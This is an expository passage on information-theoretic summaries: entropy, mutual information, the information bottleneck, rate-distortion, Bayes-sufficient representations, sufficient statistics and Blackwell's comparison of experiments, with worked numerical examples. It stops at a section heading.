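# Query-relative and query-independent summaries in compression and representation learning

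## Summaries made before the question is known

In statistics, information theory and machine learning, a summary is what someone keeps of a body of data after discarding the rest. An average summarises a column of numbers, a JPEG file summarises the raw output of a camera sensor, and a neural network's activations summarise its input. The summary is later used to answer a query, which may be a variable to predict, a function to evaluate or a decision to make. Someone who knows the query when compressing the data can make a query-relative summary, which only has to serve that query. A query-independent summary is made before the query is known, so it has to serve a set of possible queries, called its query class.

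A summary made for a known task can be much smaller than the original data. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) note that a typical image takes about a megabyte to store, while a detailed caption of about a kilobyte is enough for typical image classification. But the caption won't help someone who later wants to count the bricks in a background wall. A few quantities from information theory make it possible to state precisely when a summary is good enough for a question its maker did not foresee, and how much storage this takes.

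### Measuring what a summary keeps

For example, suppose an object is red or blue, round or square, and large or small. Each attribute is determined by an independent fair coin flip, so the eight possible objects are equally likely. X denotes the object's full description. One query will be whether colour and shape "match", meaning that the object is either red and round or blue and square.

The basic measure is entropy, which Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) while studying how to reproduce at one place a message chosen at another. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, and the entropy H(X) is the average surprise. Entropy also measures how much storage an outcome needs on average. The best code in which no codeword is the beginning of another uses between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits on average, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*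 (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) explains. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy near zero. Each of the eight objects has probability 1/8 and a surprise of three bits, so H(X) is three bits.

Entropy also measures how hard a variable is to predict. Suppose a forecaster must give probabilities for the values of Y and then pays −log₂ of the probability they gave to the value that occurs. This penalty is the log loss. With nothing to go on, the lowest average penalty anyone can reach is H(Y). After seeing X it is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The difference is the mutual information:

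I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The Shannon mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) generalizes mutual information to any loss function, defining it as the amount by which an observation reduces the average loss. With log loss, this definition gives Shannon mutual information.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for a forecaster who already holds something else, T:

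I(X;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T).

The matching query shows why the condition matters. Someone who learns only that the object is red still has even odds on whether colour and shape match, because both shapes are equally likely. The same holds for someone who learns only the shape, so each attribute alone has zero mutual information with the answer. But to someone who already knows the colour, the shape gives one full bit of information about the answer. A designer who screened attributes one at a time for relevance to this query would discard both.

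Now let T be a summary of X, made from X alone, perhaps with some added noise that has nothing to do with Y. One can count what X and T jointly reveal about Y in either order, and the totals must agree:

I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The term I(T;Y|X) is zero, since a person who has the data learns nothing more about Y from a summary of them. What remains is

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|T).

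Conditional mutual information is never negative, so a summary T never holds more information about Y than the data X did. This is the data processing inequality. It also applies to anything computed from T, so later processing cannot restore a distinction that the compression removed. T holds as much information about Y as X does if and only if I(X;Y|T) = 0, and it is then sufficient for Y.

When data X is compressed into a summary T, the information lost about a variable Y′ chosen later is I(X;Y′|T). Because T is computed from X, this equals H(Y′|T) − H(Y′|X), the extra log loss from predicting Y′ with the summary instead of the data. Dubois and colleagues measure the damage from compression as the largest value of this difference over a class of queries.

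Few people outside machine learning pay for their mistakes in log loss, so it is fair to ask whether the measure says anything about other stakes. It does. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, consider somebody who must choose the summary before learning which loss function will apply. They prove that the summary costs nothing under every loss function exactly when Y and X are independent given T, which is to say when the lost information is zero. They also bound the cost when it is not zero, and Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extend the bound to noisy summaries. If no single mistake costs more than L, the summary raises the lowest achievable average loss by at most

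(L/√2) · √(lost information),

with the information in natural units, of which one bit makes about 0.693. In the example, somebody who kept only the colour and must say whether colour and shape match will err half the time, where the full data allow no errors. The bound gives 0.59, not far above the true 0.5. The square root deserves some attention. If the lost information were a hundredth of a bit, the bound would still allow nearly six extra errors per hundred answers, so a summary that is almost sufficient comes with a weaker guarantee than the small number suggests.

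### What the compressor knows about the query

If the person compressing the data knows the query, they can store only the answer. The answer to "what colour is it?" takes one bit. The answer to the matching query, yes or no, also takes one bit, and neither the colour nor the shape has to be stored.

Designers more often know only what class the query will belong to. Yang and colleagues note that designers rarely know in advance every task that will interest them later. Suppose the query will concern either colour or shape, each of which takes one bit to record, and nobody knows which yet. The compressor must keep both bits because the query is unknown, although the person asking will use only one of them.

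A hint about the query can reduce how much the summary must keep. In *What Must Survive?*, Katende (2026) studies a setting where the compressor receives a coarse message about the coming task and must compress before the exact task is revealed. It has to preserve every distinction that could still matter given the message, and may drop the others. If the query will be about one of the three attributes and there is no hint, all three bits must be kept. A hint that reveals whether the query is about size reduces the worst case to two bits, and a hint that identifies the attribute reduces it to one. Katende's theorem concerns linear functions of a vector and counts coordinates instead of bits, but the logic is the same.

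Finally, the compressor may not know even the class. Then there is nothing they can safely discard, as a short proof below confirms.

The table gives the lost information, in bits, for several summaries of the three-bit object.

| What is kept | Bits stored | Query: colour | Query: shape | Query: match | Query: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The match answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
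| Colour and shape | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour and the match answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the colour takes one bit, and the matching query can then be answered no better than by chance. Keeping both colour and shape takes two bits and is enough to answer the matching query, even if the person who chose those attributes never thought of comparing them. Keeping the colour and the match answer preserves the same information, because together they determine the shape. The one-bit summaries are the same size but fail on different queries, so size alone does not determine which queries a summary can answer.

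An unforeseen query is safe exactly when its lost information is zero. If the object determines the query's answer, this means that the summary must also determine it, except in cases of probability zero. A summary that preserves the answers to some queries therefore also preserves any function of those answers. For example, someone who knows an object's colour and shape can also say whether it is red or round, or whether it is a blue square.

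There are 2⁸ = 256 different yes-or-no questions about eight objects, if questions with the same answer for every object count as one. A two-bit summary sorts the objects into four groups, so it can settle only the 2⁴ = 16 questions whose answer is the same throughout each group. A one-bit summary settles only four, and two of those have the same answer for all eight objects.

The claim about combining answers requires that the object determine them. When the answers depend partly on chance, a summary can preserve everything the object reveals about each answer separately and still lose information about what follows from them jointly. For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be red or blue, and a separate fair coin is flipped. One query is how the coin landed, and the other is whether the coin matches the colour, where heads matches red and tails matches blue. The object alone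 gives no information about either answer, so an empty summary loses nothing on either query. But the two answers together reveal the colour, and an empty summary loses a full bit of information about the colour.

### The coarsest state sufficient for a task family

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, avoid this complication by considering only deterministic tasks, and ask what the least demanding adequate summary looks like for a whole family of them. Let 𝓗 be a finite set of tasks, each a function h that assigns an output to every input. Call two inputs equivalent when every task in 𝓗 gives them the same output. The coarsest sufficient state, s\*, records which equivalence class an input belongs to and nothing more. ("State" here means a summary without noise, and a coarser state is one that merges more inputs.)

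Each task is constant on each class, so the class determines the output and s\* is sufficient. No coarser state is sufficient. Let s be any other state from which every task can be computed. If s has the same value on two inputs, every task must give those inputs the same output, so they are in the same class. Hence s\* can be computed from s. Statisticians call s\* minimal sufficient, meaning that it is sufficient and can be computed from every other sufficient summary.

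Adding tasks to the family never makes this state coarser. Suppose 𝓗₂ contains every task in 𝓗₁. Two inputs that are equivalent under 𝓗₂ get the same output from every task in 𝓗₂, including those in 𝓗₁, so they are also equivalent under 𝓗₁. The larger family may split classes or leave them unchanged, but it cannot merge them. In the three-bit example, the matching query alone needs two classes, and adding the colour query makes four. Adding the shape query leaves it at four, because colour and the match answer already determine shape. Adding the size query then makes eight.

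The companion result is an impossibility result. If two inputs produce the same state, any fixed decoding rule gives the same output for both, so on a task that must separate them, it is wrong for at least one. More labelled examples or a larger decoder will not help, because the state doesn't contain the information needed to tell the inputs apart.

How much this hurts depends on how often such inputs turn up. Meng and colleagues measure it by the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible guess from the state:

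B = E[1 − max over y of Pr(h(X) = y | s(X))].

If the summary keeps only colour, the matching query has a Bayes error of one half. But in a warehouse where every red object is round and every blue one is square, the answer is always yes and the error is zero, even though the summary still doesn't distinguish red round objects from red square ones. The same summary would fail if red square objects arrived. Whether a summary is adequate therefore depends on the summary, the query and the population of inputs together, and a test on a narrow population can miss a distinction that the summary has already lost.

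Both results allow the decoder to be any function. A scrambled but reversible copy of the data loses no information by this standard, but a simple predictor may still be unable to extract any information from it. Meng and colleagues also test this separate kind of failure in trained networks.

When every query is allowed, any two different inputs can be separated by asking "is it this one?" about either. No two inputs are then equivalent, so the coarsest sufficient state is the data themselves, up to a change of labels, and storing it takes H(X) bits. A short list of unrelated questions can require as much storage as the list of all questions. Colour, shape and size already require all three bits, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to tell 1,024 objects apart.

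The result of Dubois and colleagues puts the same point in terms of savings. They let the designer declare some inputs interchangeable, for instance an image and a slightly cropped version of it, and promise good answers only to queries that respect the declaration. If M(X) names the set of interchangeable inputs to which X belongs, the number of bits needed to answer all such queries without loss is

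H(M(X)) = H(X) − H(X|M(X)).

The saving is the information about which member of its set X is. If the designer treats no two values as interchangeable, each set has one member, the saving is zero, and the formula reduces to lossless storage. Every saving comes from queries that someone is willing to give up, whether or not they have listed them. For example, someone who keeps only two bits of the three-bit object can no longer answer 240 of its 256 yes-or-no questions.

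## The information bottleneck: compressing toward a named variable

If savings in storage come only from abandoning queries, a designer needs a way to specify which queries matter. In the information bottleneck method, the designer names a single relevance variable Y, and an optimisation then selects the features of the data that help to predict it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) motivate this with speech in *The information bottleneck method*. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the information about the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, so it suits speech recognition but not speaker identification. The choice of Y therefore determines which details of the same recording are relevant.

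### The price of a lost bit

The method lets the summary be noisy. For each input x, a distribution p(t|x) gives the probability of storing each codeword t. Tishby and colleagues choose the distribution that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the information that the summary keeps about the data, and the second is the part that helps with Y. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. Since I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y) minus the lost information about Y, and I(X;Y) is fixed, the same summary minimises

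I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T).

So β is the number of bits the designer will store to keep one more bit about Y. At β = 0 every input gets the same codeword, so the summary stores nothing. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby point out in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck* that storing nothing remains optimal up to β = 1, because a summary never holds more information about Y than about X. Larger values of β allow more detail. The highest attainable I(T;Y) forms a concave curve when plotted against I(X;T), and where the curve is smooth, the summary chosen at β lies where the slope is 1/β.

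For a summary without noise, the compression term I(X;T) equals H(T), the number of bits stored in the earlier examples. A noisy summary also contains randomness unrelated to X, which I(X;T) excludes. Compressing a long run of independent inputs together can bring storage close to I(X;T) bits per input, but this is generally not possible for a single input.

### Four inputs and two questions

Suppose X takes four equally likely values, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.05 for the first value, 0.45 for the second, 0.55 for the third and 0.95 for the fourth. Then X holds 0.36 bits of information about Y. The best guess for Y is 0 for the first two values and 1 for the last two, and it is right 75% of the time.

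A natural one-bit summary merges the lower pair of inputs into one value and the upper pair into another. The best achievable accuracy stays at 75%, because the best guess is the same for both inputs in each pair. But the information about Y falls from 0.36 to 0.19 bits. A forecaster who sees only the summary must forecast either 25% or 75%, and can no longer tell a near certainty from a near coin flip.

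Let a new variable Y′ be 1 for inputs 1 and 3, and 0 for inputs 2 and 4. The full data determine Y′ exactly. Each merged pair contains one input with Y′ = 1 and one with Y′ = 0, so Y′ is equally likely to be either value given the summary. The summary therefore loses the entire bit of information that the data held about Y′. Checking the summary's accuracy on Y would not reveal this loss.

The table compares it with two other groupings.

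| Groups | I(X;T), bits | Information about Y, bits | Best accuracy on Y | Information about Y′, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 all separate | 2 | 0.360 | 75% | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 0.189 | 75% | 0 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.811 | 0.228 | 72.5% | 0.311 |
| {1}, {2, 3} and {4} | 1.5 | 0.357 | 72.5% | 0.5 |

Separating input 1 from the rest takes less storage and keeps more information about Y than grouping the inputs into lower and upper pairs. It therefore scores better on the bottleneck objective at every positive β, even though it makes more errors.

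### Solving for the summary

Setting the derivative of the functional to zero gives three equations that the best summary must satisfy together:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = [1 / p(t)] Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting Y with p(y|t) when the true distribution is p(y|x). Z makes the probabilities for each input add up to one. The first equation assigns each input mostly to codewords with a similar distribution over Y, and a larger β makes the assignment depend more on that similarity. The other two compute how often each codeword appears and the distribution of Y given that codeword. Tishby and colleagues call the equations self-consistent because each depends on the others, and solve them by starting with a guess and updating the three distributions in turn.

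With β = 5, suppose the iteration starts from the lower and upper pairs, so that the low codeword forecasts 25% and the high one 75%. Input 2, at 45%, has a divergence of 0.14 bits from the low codeword and 0.29 bits from the high one. The first update assigns input 2 to the low codeword with probability 63%, and input 1 with probability above 99%. The low forecast then moves to 27%, and after a few more rounds the two probabilities settle near 62% and 99%. The functional falls from 0.06 to −0.29, but separating input 1 from the rest would lower it to −0.33. The iteration never reaches that solution because it starts from a symmetric arrangement and every update preserves the symmetry.

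Tishby and colleagues prove that their algorithm's updates converge, but the proof does not guarantee a unique solution, because the functional is convex in each distribution separately but not in all of them jointly. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, show that the problem itself is hard by converting the question of whether a graph contains k mutually connected points into a bottleneck problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the optimal value for every joint distribution, or even approximate it to within an additive error of order n^−(1+α), for any fixed α > 0, where n is the number of possible inputs. These are worst-case results, and several useful cases have exact solutions.

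Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best summary is a noisy linear projection of X. Each direction in the data has a number λ, the share of its variance that remains once Y is known. The summary keeps nothing about a direction until β exceeds 1/(1 − λ). A direction with λ = 0.1 enters at β ≈ 1.1, and one with λ = 0.9 enters at β = 10. If a later query depends on the second direction, a summary made with β = 5 contains nothing about it.

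The equations also assume the joint distribution of X and Y is known, but in practice people have only samples. Shamir and colleagues prove that, for a fixed summary with k codewords, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from m samples is of order k log m/√m when m is large. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a small summary can be easier to assess than the distribution it came from. But the samples have to include Y, so this estimate is impossible for a variable nobody recorded.

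With images, even the sums over inputs are too large to compute. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a substitute that uses neural networks, the deep variational information bottleneck. One network produces noisy codes, a second predicts Y from them, and a penalty discourages codes that deviate from a fixed reference distribution. Training improves a bound on the functional instead of the functional itself. With two-dimensional codes for handwritten digits, weighting compression more heavily makes the digit classes overlap, and past some point the codes lose nearly all information about the class.

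### Rate-distortion theory with the distortion left open

The exponential form of the first equation comes from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of compression with errors. There the designer supplies a distortion function d(x,t), which scores how badly codeword t represents input x. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps the average score within D:

R(D) = min I(X;T), subject to E[d(X,T)] ≤ D.

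Its solution has the same form as the bottleneck's, with d(x,t) in place of the divergence. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing d arbitrarily amounts to choosing features arbitrarily. For example, nobody can write down the correct distortion for speech without knowing which parts of the sound a listener uses. In the bottleneck, the designer names Y, and the divergence comes out of the calculation. The divergence averaged over inputs and codewords equals I(X;Y|T), the lost information about Y. For the lower and upper pairs, the divergences are 0.21 bits for the outer inputs and 0.14 for the inner ones. Their average, 0.17 bits, is the drop in information from 0.36 to 0.19.

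This freedom means that the bottleneck iteration may miss the global minimum, which the corresponding iteration in ordinary rate-distortion theory finds. Codewords in the ordinary theory have fixed meanings, but a bottleneck codeword's meaning is its forecast p(y|t), which changes as inputs move between codewords.

Later work turned the analogy into an exact correspondence. Suppose an encoder sees X, and a decoder must give a probability distribution for Y and pay log loss. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the lowest rate for an average loss of at most D is

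R(D) = min I(X;T), subject to H(Y|T) ≤ D.

Setting D = H(Y) − a turns the condition into I(T;Y) ≥ a, which is the bottleneck's trade-off in constrained form. Wu and Joudeh (2025), in *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems*, trace the connection to Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues and to Harremoës and Tishby, and credit Courtade and Weissman with formalising it in terms of log loss. A designer who measures relevance by mutual information has therefore still chosen a loss function, log loss.

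### When β goes to infinity

As β grows, the objective penalises any loss of information about Y more heavily. The first equation depends on an input only through its forecast p(y|x), so it always treats two inputs with the same forecast the same way. In the limit the optimal summary records only the forecast, which makes it minimal sufficient for Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck as a relaxation of minimal sufficiency, since it allows noise in the summary and some loss of information about Y. The link is strongest for discrete data. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) notes that for continuous X only one direction of the equivalence holds, which breaks the formal connection between minimising the functional and finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

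In the four-input example, all four forecasts differ, so the limit keeps both bits and happens to preserve the information about Y′. If inputs 1 and 2 both had a probability of 0.25 and inputs 3 and 4 both had 0.75, the minimal sufficient summary for Y would record only whether the input was in the lower or upper pair, and it would lose all information about Y′.

*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) proves that, at every β, an optimal summary holds no information about differences between inputs that share a value of Z, where Z is any function of X that is sufficient for Y. Averaging the encoding rule of any summary T over all inputs with the same Z leaves the amount of information about Y unchanged and reduces I(X;T) by exactly I(X;T|Z), the information T held about those differences. If an optimal summary held any such information, the averaged version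 would be better.

For example, let X consist of a fair bit Z and d further fair bits W, all independent, and let Y be a noisy copy of Z. Copying W into the summary adds d bits but no information about Y, so an optimal summary contains no information about W. It therefore can't help answer a later query about W, even though X contains W in full. For this reason, Armstrong insists that designers check sufficiency separately for each new target.

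### When the data determine the answer

In many classification problems each input has one correct label, so Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that in this case varying β does not produce the full range of trade-offs between compression and prediction.

A summary cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X, and it cannot hold more than H(Y). When Y = f(X), summaries can reach both limits. Let T reveal the label with probability a and otherwise show a blank. Then I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both equal a·H(Y). The curve of best summaries climbs with a slope of exactly one until it reaches H(Y), and then it is flat. Every bit of storage on the climb buys one bit about Y. If β is below 1, none of these bits is worth its price, and the best summary is a constant. If β is above 1, all of them are, and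 the best summary is the label. At β = 1 every point on the climb ties. A designer who wants something in between will not find it by adjusting β. (Kolchinsky and colleagues attach β to the compression term, which inverts its values. Armstrong derives the result in the convention used here.)

The proposed remedy squares I(X;T) in the functional. Each additional bit then adds a larger penalty than the one before, and each value of the trade-off parameter corresponds to a single point on the curve.

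Squaring does not help with their second objection, that an optimal summary may be useless. A designer who wants a summary to keep half the information about a photograph's label might hope that it will merge similar breeds of dog and keep dogs separate from teapots. A summary that reveals the exact label half the time, at random, gets the same score, but it cannot show whether the photograph is of a dog the other half of the time, as the first summary always can. A little noise in the labels does not remove these problems. If Y is within ε of being a function of X, the functional's optima all lie within about −ε log ε of the corner where the summary is the label.

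Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that encoded each image in two noisy units. The ordinary functional produced only three kinds of solution. One kept about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, though identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits. Another had ten tight clusters, one per digit, and the third mapped every image to a single point. With the squared term, the number of clusters fell from ten to six, three and one as the researchers raised the weight on compression. But the groupings made little sense. In one three-cluster solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Runs with nearly the same score would therefore allow different questions to be answered later.

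### The same variable under a different loss

Even once Y is named, which distinctions between inputs to keep depends on whether predictions are scored by log loss or by accuracy. In the four-input example, merging inputs 2 and 3 loses only 0.004 bits of information about Y, one per cent of the total, because their forecasts of 45% and 55% are almost the same. But the best guess of Y differs between these two inputs, so merging them cuts accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. The square-root bound of Györfi, Linder and Walk would allow a drop of 3.5 points here. Merging input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4 instead loses almost half the information but leaves accuracy unchanged.

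The best summary also depends on the losses assigned to the two kinds of error. Suppose Y = 1 is a fault, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed fault has a loss of 9. Raising the alarm is then better whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10%, which is true of every input except the first. A summary for this decision has to separate input 1 from the other three and can drop everything else. If the summary instead groups the inputs into the lower and upper pairs, the best policy is to raise the alarm every time, and the average loss rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

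Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, makes this dependence part of the definition. A summary is Bayes-sufficient for a joint distribution and a loss if someone who sees only the summary can always choose an action that is optimal given the full data. If every input has a single optimal action, the Bayes quotient groups inputs by that action. A summary is then Bayes-sufficient exactly when it determines the input's group, and Bayes-minimal when it also contains nothing more. Blackwell's theory of experiments, by contrast, compares summaries across all losses.

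The table sets out what the quotient contains for some common losses, with the number of bits it needs in the four-input example.

| Loss | What the summary must determine | Bits, four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (right or wrong) | The most probable class | 1 |
| Squared error | The mean of Y given X | 2 |
| Brier score for a yes-or-no variable | The probability that Y = 1 | 2 |
| Log loss with finitely many classes | The probability of every class | 2 |
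| Any strictly proper scoring rule | The whole distribution of Y given X | 2 |

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises a forecaster's expected loss. The last four rows agree in the example because Y has only two values, so its mean determines its distribution. They can differ when Y has more values. If Y is certain to be 5 for one input and equally likely to be 0 or 10 for another, its mean is the same for both. Merging the two inputs therefore doesn't increase the minimum expected squared error, but it does increase the minimum expected log loss.

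When actions tie for optimal, there may be no single coarsest quotient of the inputs. If actions a and b are both optimal for one input and only a is optimal for another, a summary may merge the two inputs, because a works for both. Now suppose the optimal actions for three inputs are a or b, b or c, and a or c. Any two of these inputs can share a codeword, but all three cannot, because no action is optimal for all of them. There are therefore three equally coarse ways to summarise them.

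Log loss is the cautious choice among the losses in the table, because a summary that loses no information about Y is safe under every other loss too. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) cites a further argument from Painsky and Wornell, who showed that in binary classification, minimising log loss also minimises an upper bound on any smooth, convex and proper loss. Accuracy is neither smooth nor convex, so that result does not cover it, and merging inputs 2 and 3 shows that a tiny increase in log loss can still reduce accuracy. Keeping all the information about Y also takes two bits here, whereas a designer who cared only about accuracy would need one.

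### What trained encoders keep

Sevetlidis tested whether neural networks follow this pattern, starting with a larger version of the four-input example. A hidden sign takes two values and a hidden level takes five, and all ten combinations are equally likely. When the sign is positive, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. When the sign is negative, each probability is one minus the corresponding value. The more likely class depends only on the sign, but a good probability forecast needs the level too. The sign alone gives the best possible accuracy, but its log loss is 0.562 nats, compared with 0.504 for sign and level together. Adding an irrelevant coordinate with seven values leaves the achievable log loss at 0.504, but predictors fitted to 10,000 examples did slightly worse with it, at 0.507 nats on average, because they had more cases to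 estimate.

Sevetlidis then trained encoders on noisy continuous observations generated from the sign and level. Some learned to output the more likely class and others the probability that Y = 1, each with either a tight or a wide internal representation. Sevetlidis then froze the encoders and trained small predictors, called probes, to recover the hidden variables from their representations. Over 30 random seeds, the probes recovered the sign almost perfectly from every encoder. Their accuracy on the level was 20% for the tight classification encoder, the same as guessing, 31% for the wide classification encoder, 28% for the tight probability encoder and 48% for the wide probability encoder.

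Spare capacity thus preserved some information that the classification task did not need. The gain was modest, however. A wide encoder with random weights gave 35%, so the level was slightly harder to recover from the trained encoder than from an untrained one. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, since it may only be scrambled.

The second experiment used photographs from iNaturalist, which come with a biological taxonomy. Sevetlidis selected 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. The encoders started from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on the ImageNet collection, and learned to predict family, genus or species. Wide representations had 512 dimensions and bottlenecks had 64. Linear probes on the frozen encoders then gave these accuracies, averaged over five seeds:

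| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, no further training | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Trained on family, bottleneck | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on family, wide | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on genus, wide | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on species, bottleneck | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
| Trained on species, wide | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

Training on family improved the answers about family but made species harder to read than in the network's original state. With the bottleneck, species accuracy fell by almost 15 points. The small number of dimensions cannot fully explain this drop, since the species encoder reached 51.5% with the same 64 dimensions; how the encoder used them depended on the named target.

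Even so, the family bottleneck was far from the minimal summary for family. Guessing a species from an image's family alone would be right about 14% of the time, while the probe was right 31.5% of the time. When Sevetlidis supplied the true family and limited the probe's choices to species in that family, accuracy was 36.6% for the family bottleneck, 49.8% for the wide family encoder and 62.5% for the wide species encoder.

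The iNaturalist experiment varies the label and not the loss, so it is more relevant to the choice of Y than to the table of losses. Training on species instead of family also lowered family accuracy only slightly. Summing the wide species encoder's probabilities within each family gave 81.4% accuracy on family, less than a percentage point below the encoder trained on family through a bottleneck.

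## Sufficient statistics: summaries for every decision about a parameter

Even after a designer names a relevance variable, the best summary can depend on the loss function. But statisticians have long known of summaries that work for every loss function. If the data come from a known family of distributions and only a parameter θ is unknown, one summary can serve every estimate of θ, every test of θ and every decision that depends on it.

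In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) describes the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". The statistician replaces more figures than anyone can take in with a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. Fisher treats the figures as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population whose distribution depends on a few parameters. Information is relevant if it helps to estimate those parameters.

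A statistic is anything calculated from the sample. It is sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter. For example, one can estimate the spread of a normal distribution from the average absolute deviation or from the average squared deviation. Both estimates approach the true value in large samples, but the first needs 14% more observations to be as precise. Fisher proved that the average squared deviation holds all the relevant information.

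### The count of heads

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ and the flips are independent. A particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This expression does not depend on the order of the flips, so given k heads, every ordering is equally likely whatever θ is, and the order adds no information about θ beyond the count. In the modern definition, T is sufficient for θ if the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. This is the condition I(X;Y|T) = 0 with θ as Y, and it holds under every prior distribution for θ.

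The factorization theorem offers a quick test. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x),

where only g involves θ, and g depends on the data only through T. If the probability splits this way, dividing it by the total over all data sets with the same T cancels g, and what remains does not involve θ. Conversely, if T is sufficient, then p(x|θ) is the probability of T given θ times the probability of x given T, and the second of these can serve as h. For the coin, h(x) = 1.

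The full sequence is also sufficient, and so is the pair of counts for the first and second halves. The total count is minimal sufficient because it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic has the same value for two data sets exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every θ. For sequences with k and j heads, the ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))ᵏ⁻ʲ, which is constant in θ only if k = j. A record of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits, while the count fits in ten. Blocker and Meng (2013) note in *The potential and perils of preprocessing* that the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each θ, is always a minimal sufficient statistic. One number is enough to specify that function for the coin, but other models may need many more.

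### Blackwell's theorem

Someone who has only the count can put k heads and n − k tails in random order. For every θ, the shuffled sequence has the same distribution as the original. Any rule designed for the full sequence therefore has the same expected loss on the shuffled one, so the count can be stored before anyone knows what the decision will be.

David Blackwell extended this reasoning to any two experiments. An experiment here is a set of distributions over outcomes, one for each possible state of the world. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who sees A's outcome can generate B's outcome by a random procedure that does not use the true state. Blackwell's theorem makes three conditions equivalent:

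1. B is a garbling of A.
2. For every decision rule based on B, some rule based on A takes each action with the same probability in every state.
3. Every decision maker, with any prior and any loss function, can do at least as well with A as with B.

Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that the first condition implies the third, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

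The shuffling argument shows why garbling is enough, because a person with A can simulate B and then do whatever they would have done with B. To prove the converse, we need to show that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is strictly better in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) constructs such a problem geometrically, using B's possible outcomes as the available actions. Each decision rule based on A produces a table with the probability of each action in each state. The set of these tables is convex because a decision maker can randomise between two rules. If B is not a garbling of A, then B's own table lies outside the set, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients assign a number to each combination of state and action. If these numbers are the payoffs and all states are equally likely, the decision maker has a higher expected payoff with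 B than with any rule based on A.

One of Blackwell's examples shows how demanding the comparison is. In three possible states, experiment A succeeds with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively, and experiment B with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. A cannot be used to imitate B, even though A looks far more useful. Someone attempting the imitation can only choose how often to report success after each of A's two outcomes, so the three resulting probabilities are always evenly spaced, and B's are not.

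So there must be a decision for which B is better. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and a bet wins 1 in the first and third states and loses 2 in the second. After a failure in A, the first state is twice as likely as the second, and the bet breaks even on average. After a success, the third state is twice as likely as the second, and the bet again breaks even, so A doesn't help in deciding whether to bet. Betting only when B succeeds gains (0.49 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003 on average.

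Many pairs of experiments are therefore incomparable, but a summary is always comparable with its data, because anyone with the data can compute the summary. The summary is as good as the data for every decision about θ exactly when someone can regenerate the data from it without knowing θ, as with the shuffled coin flips.

### When a summary is nearly sufficient

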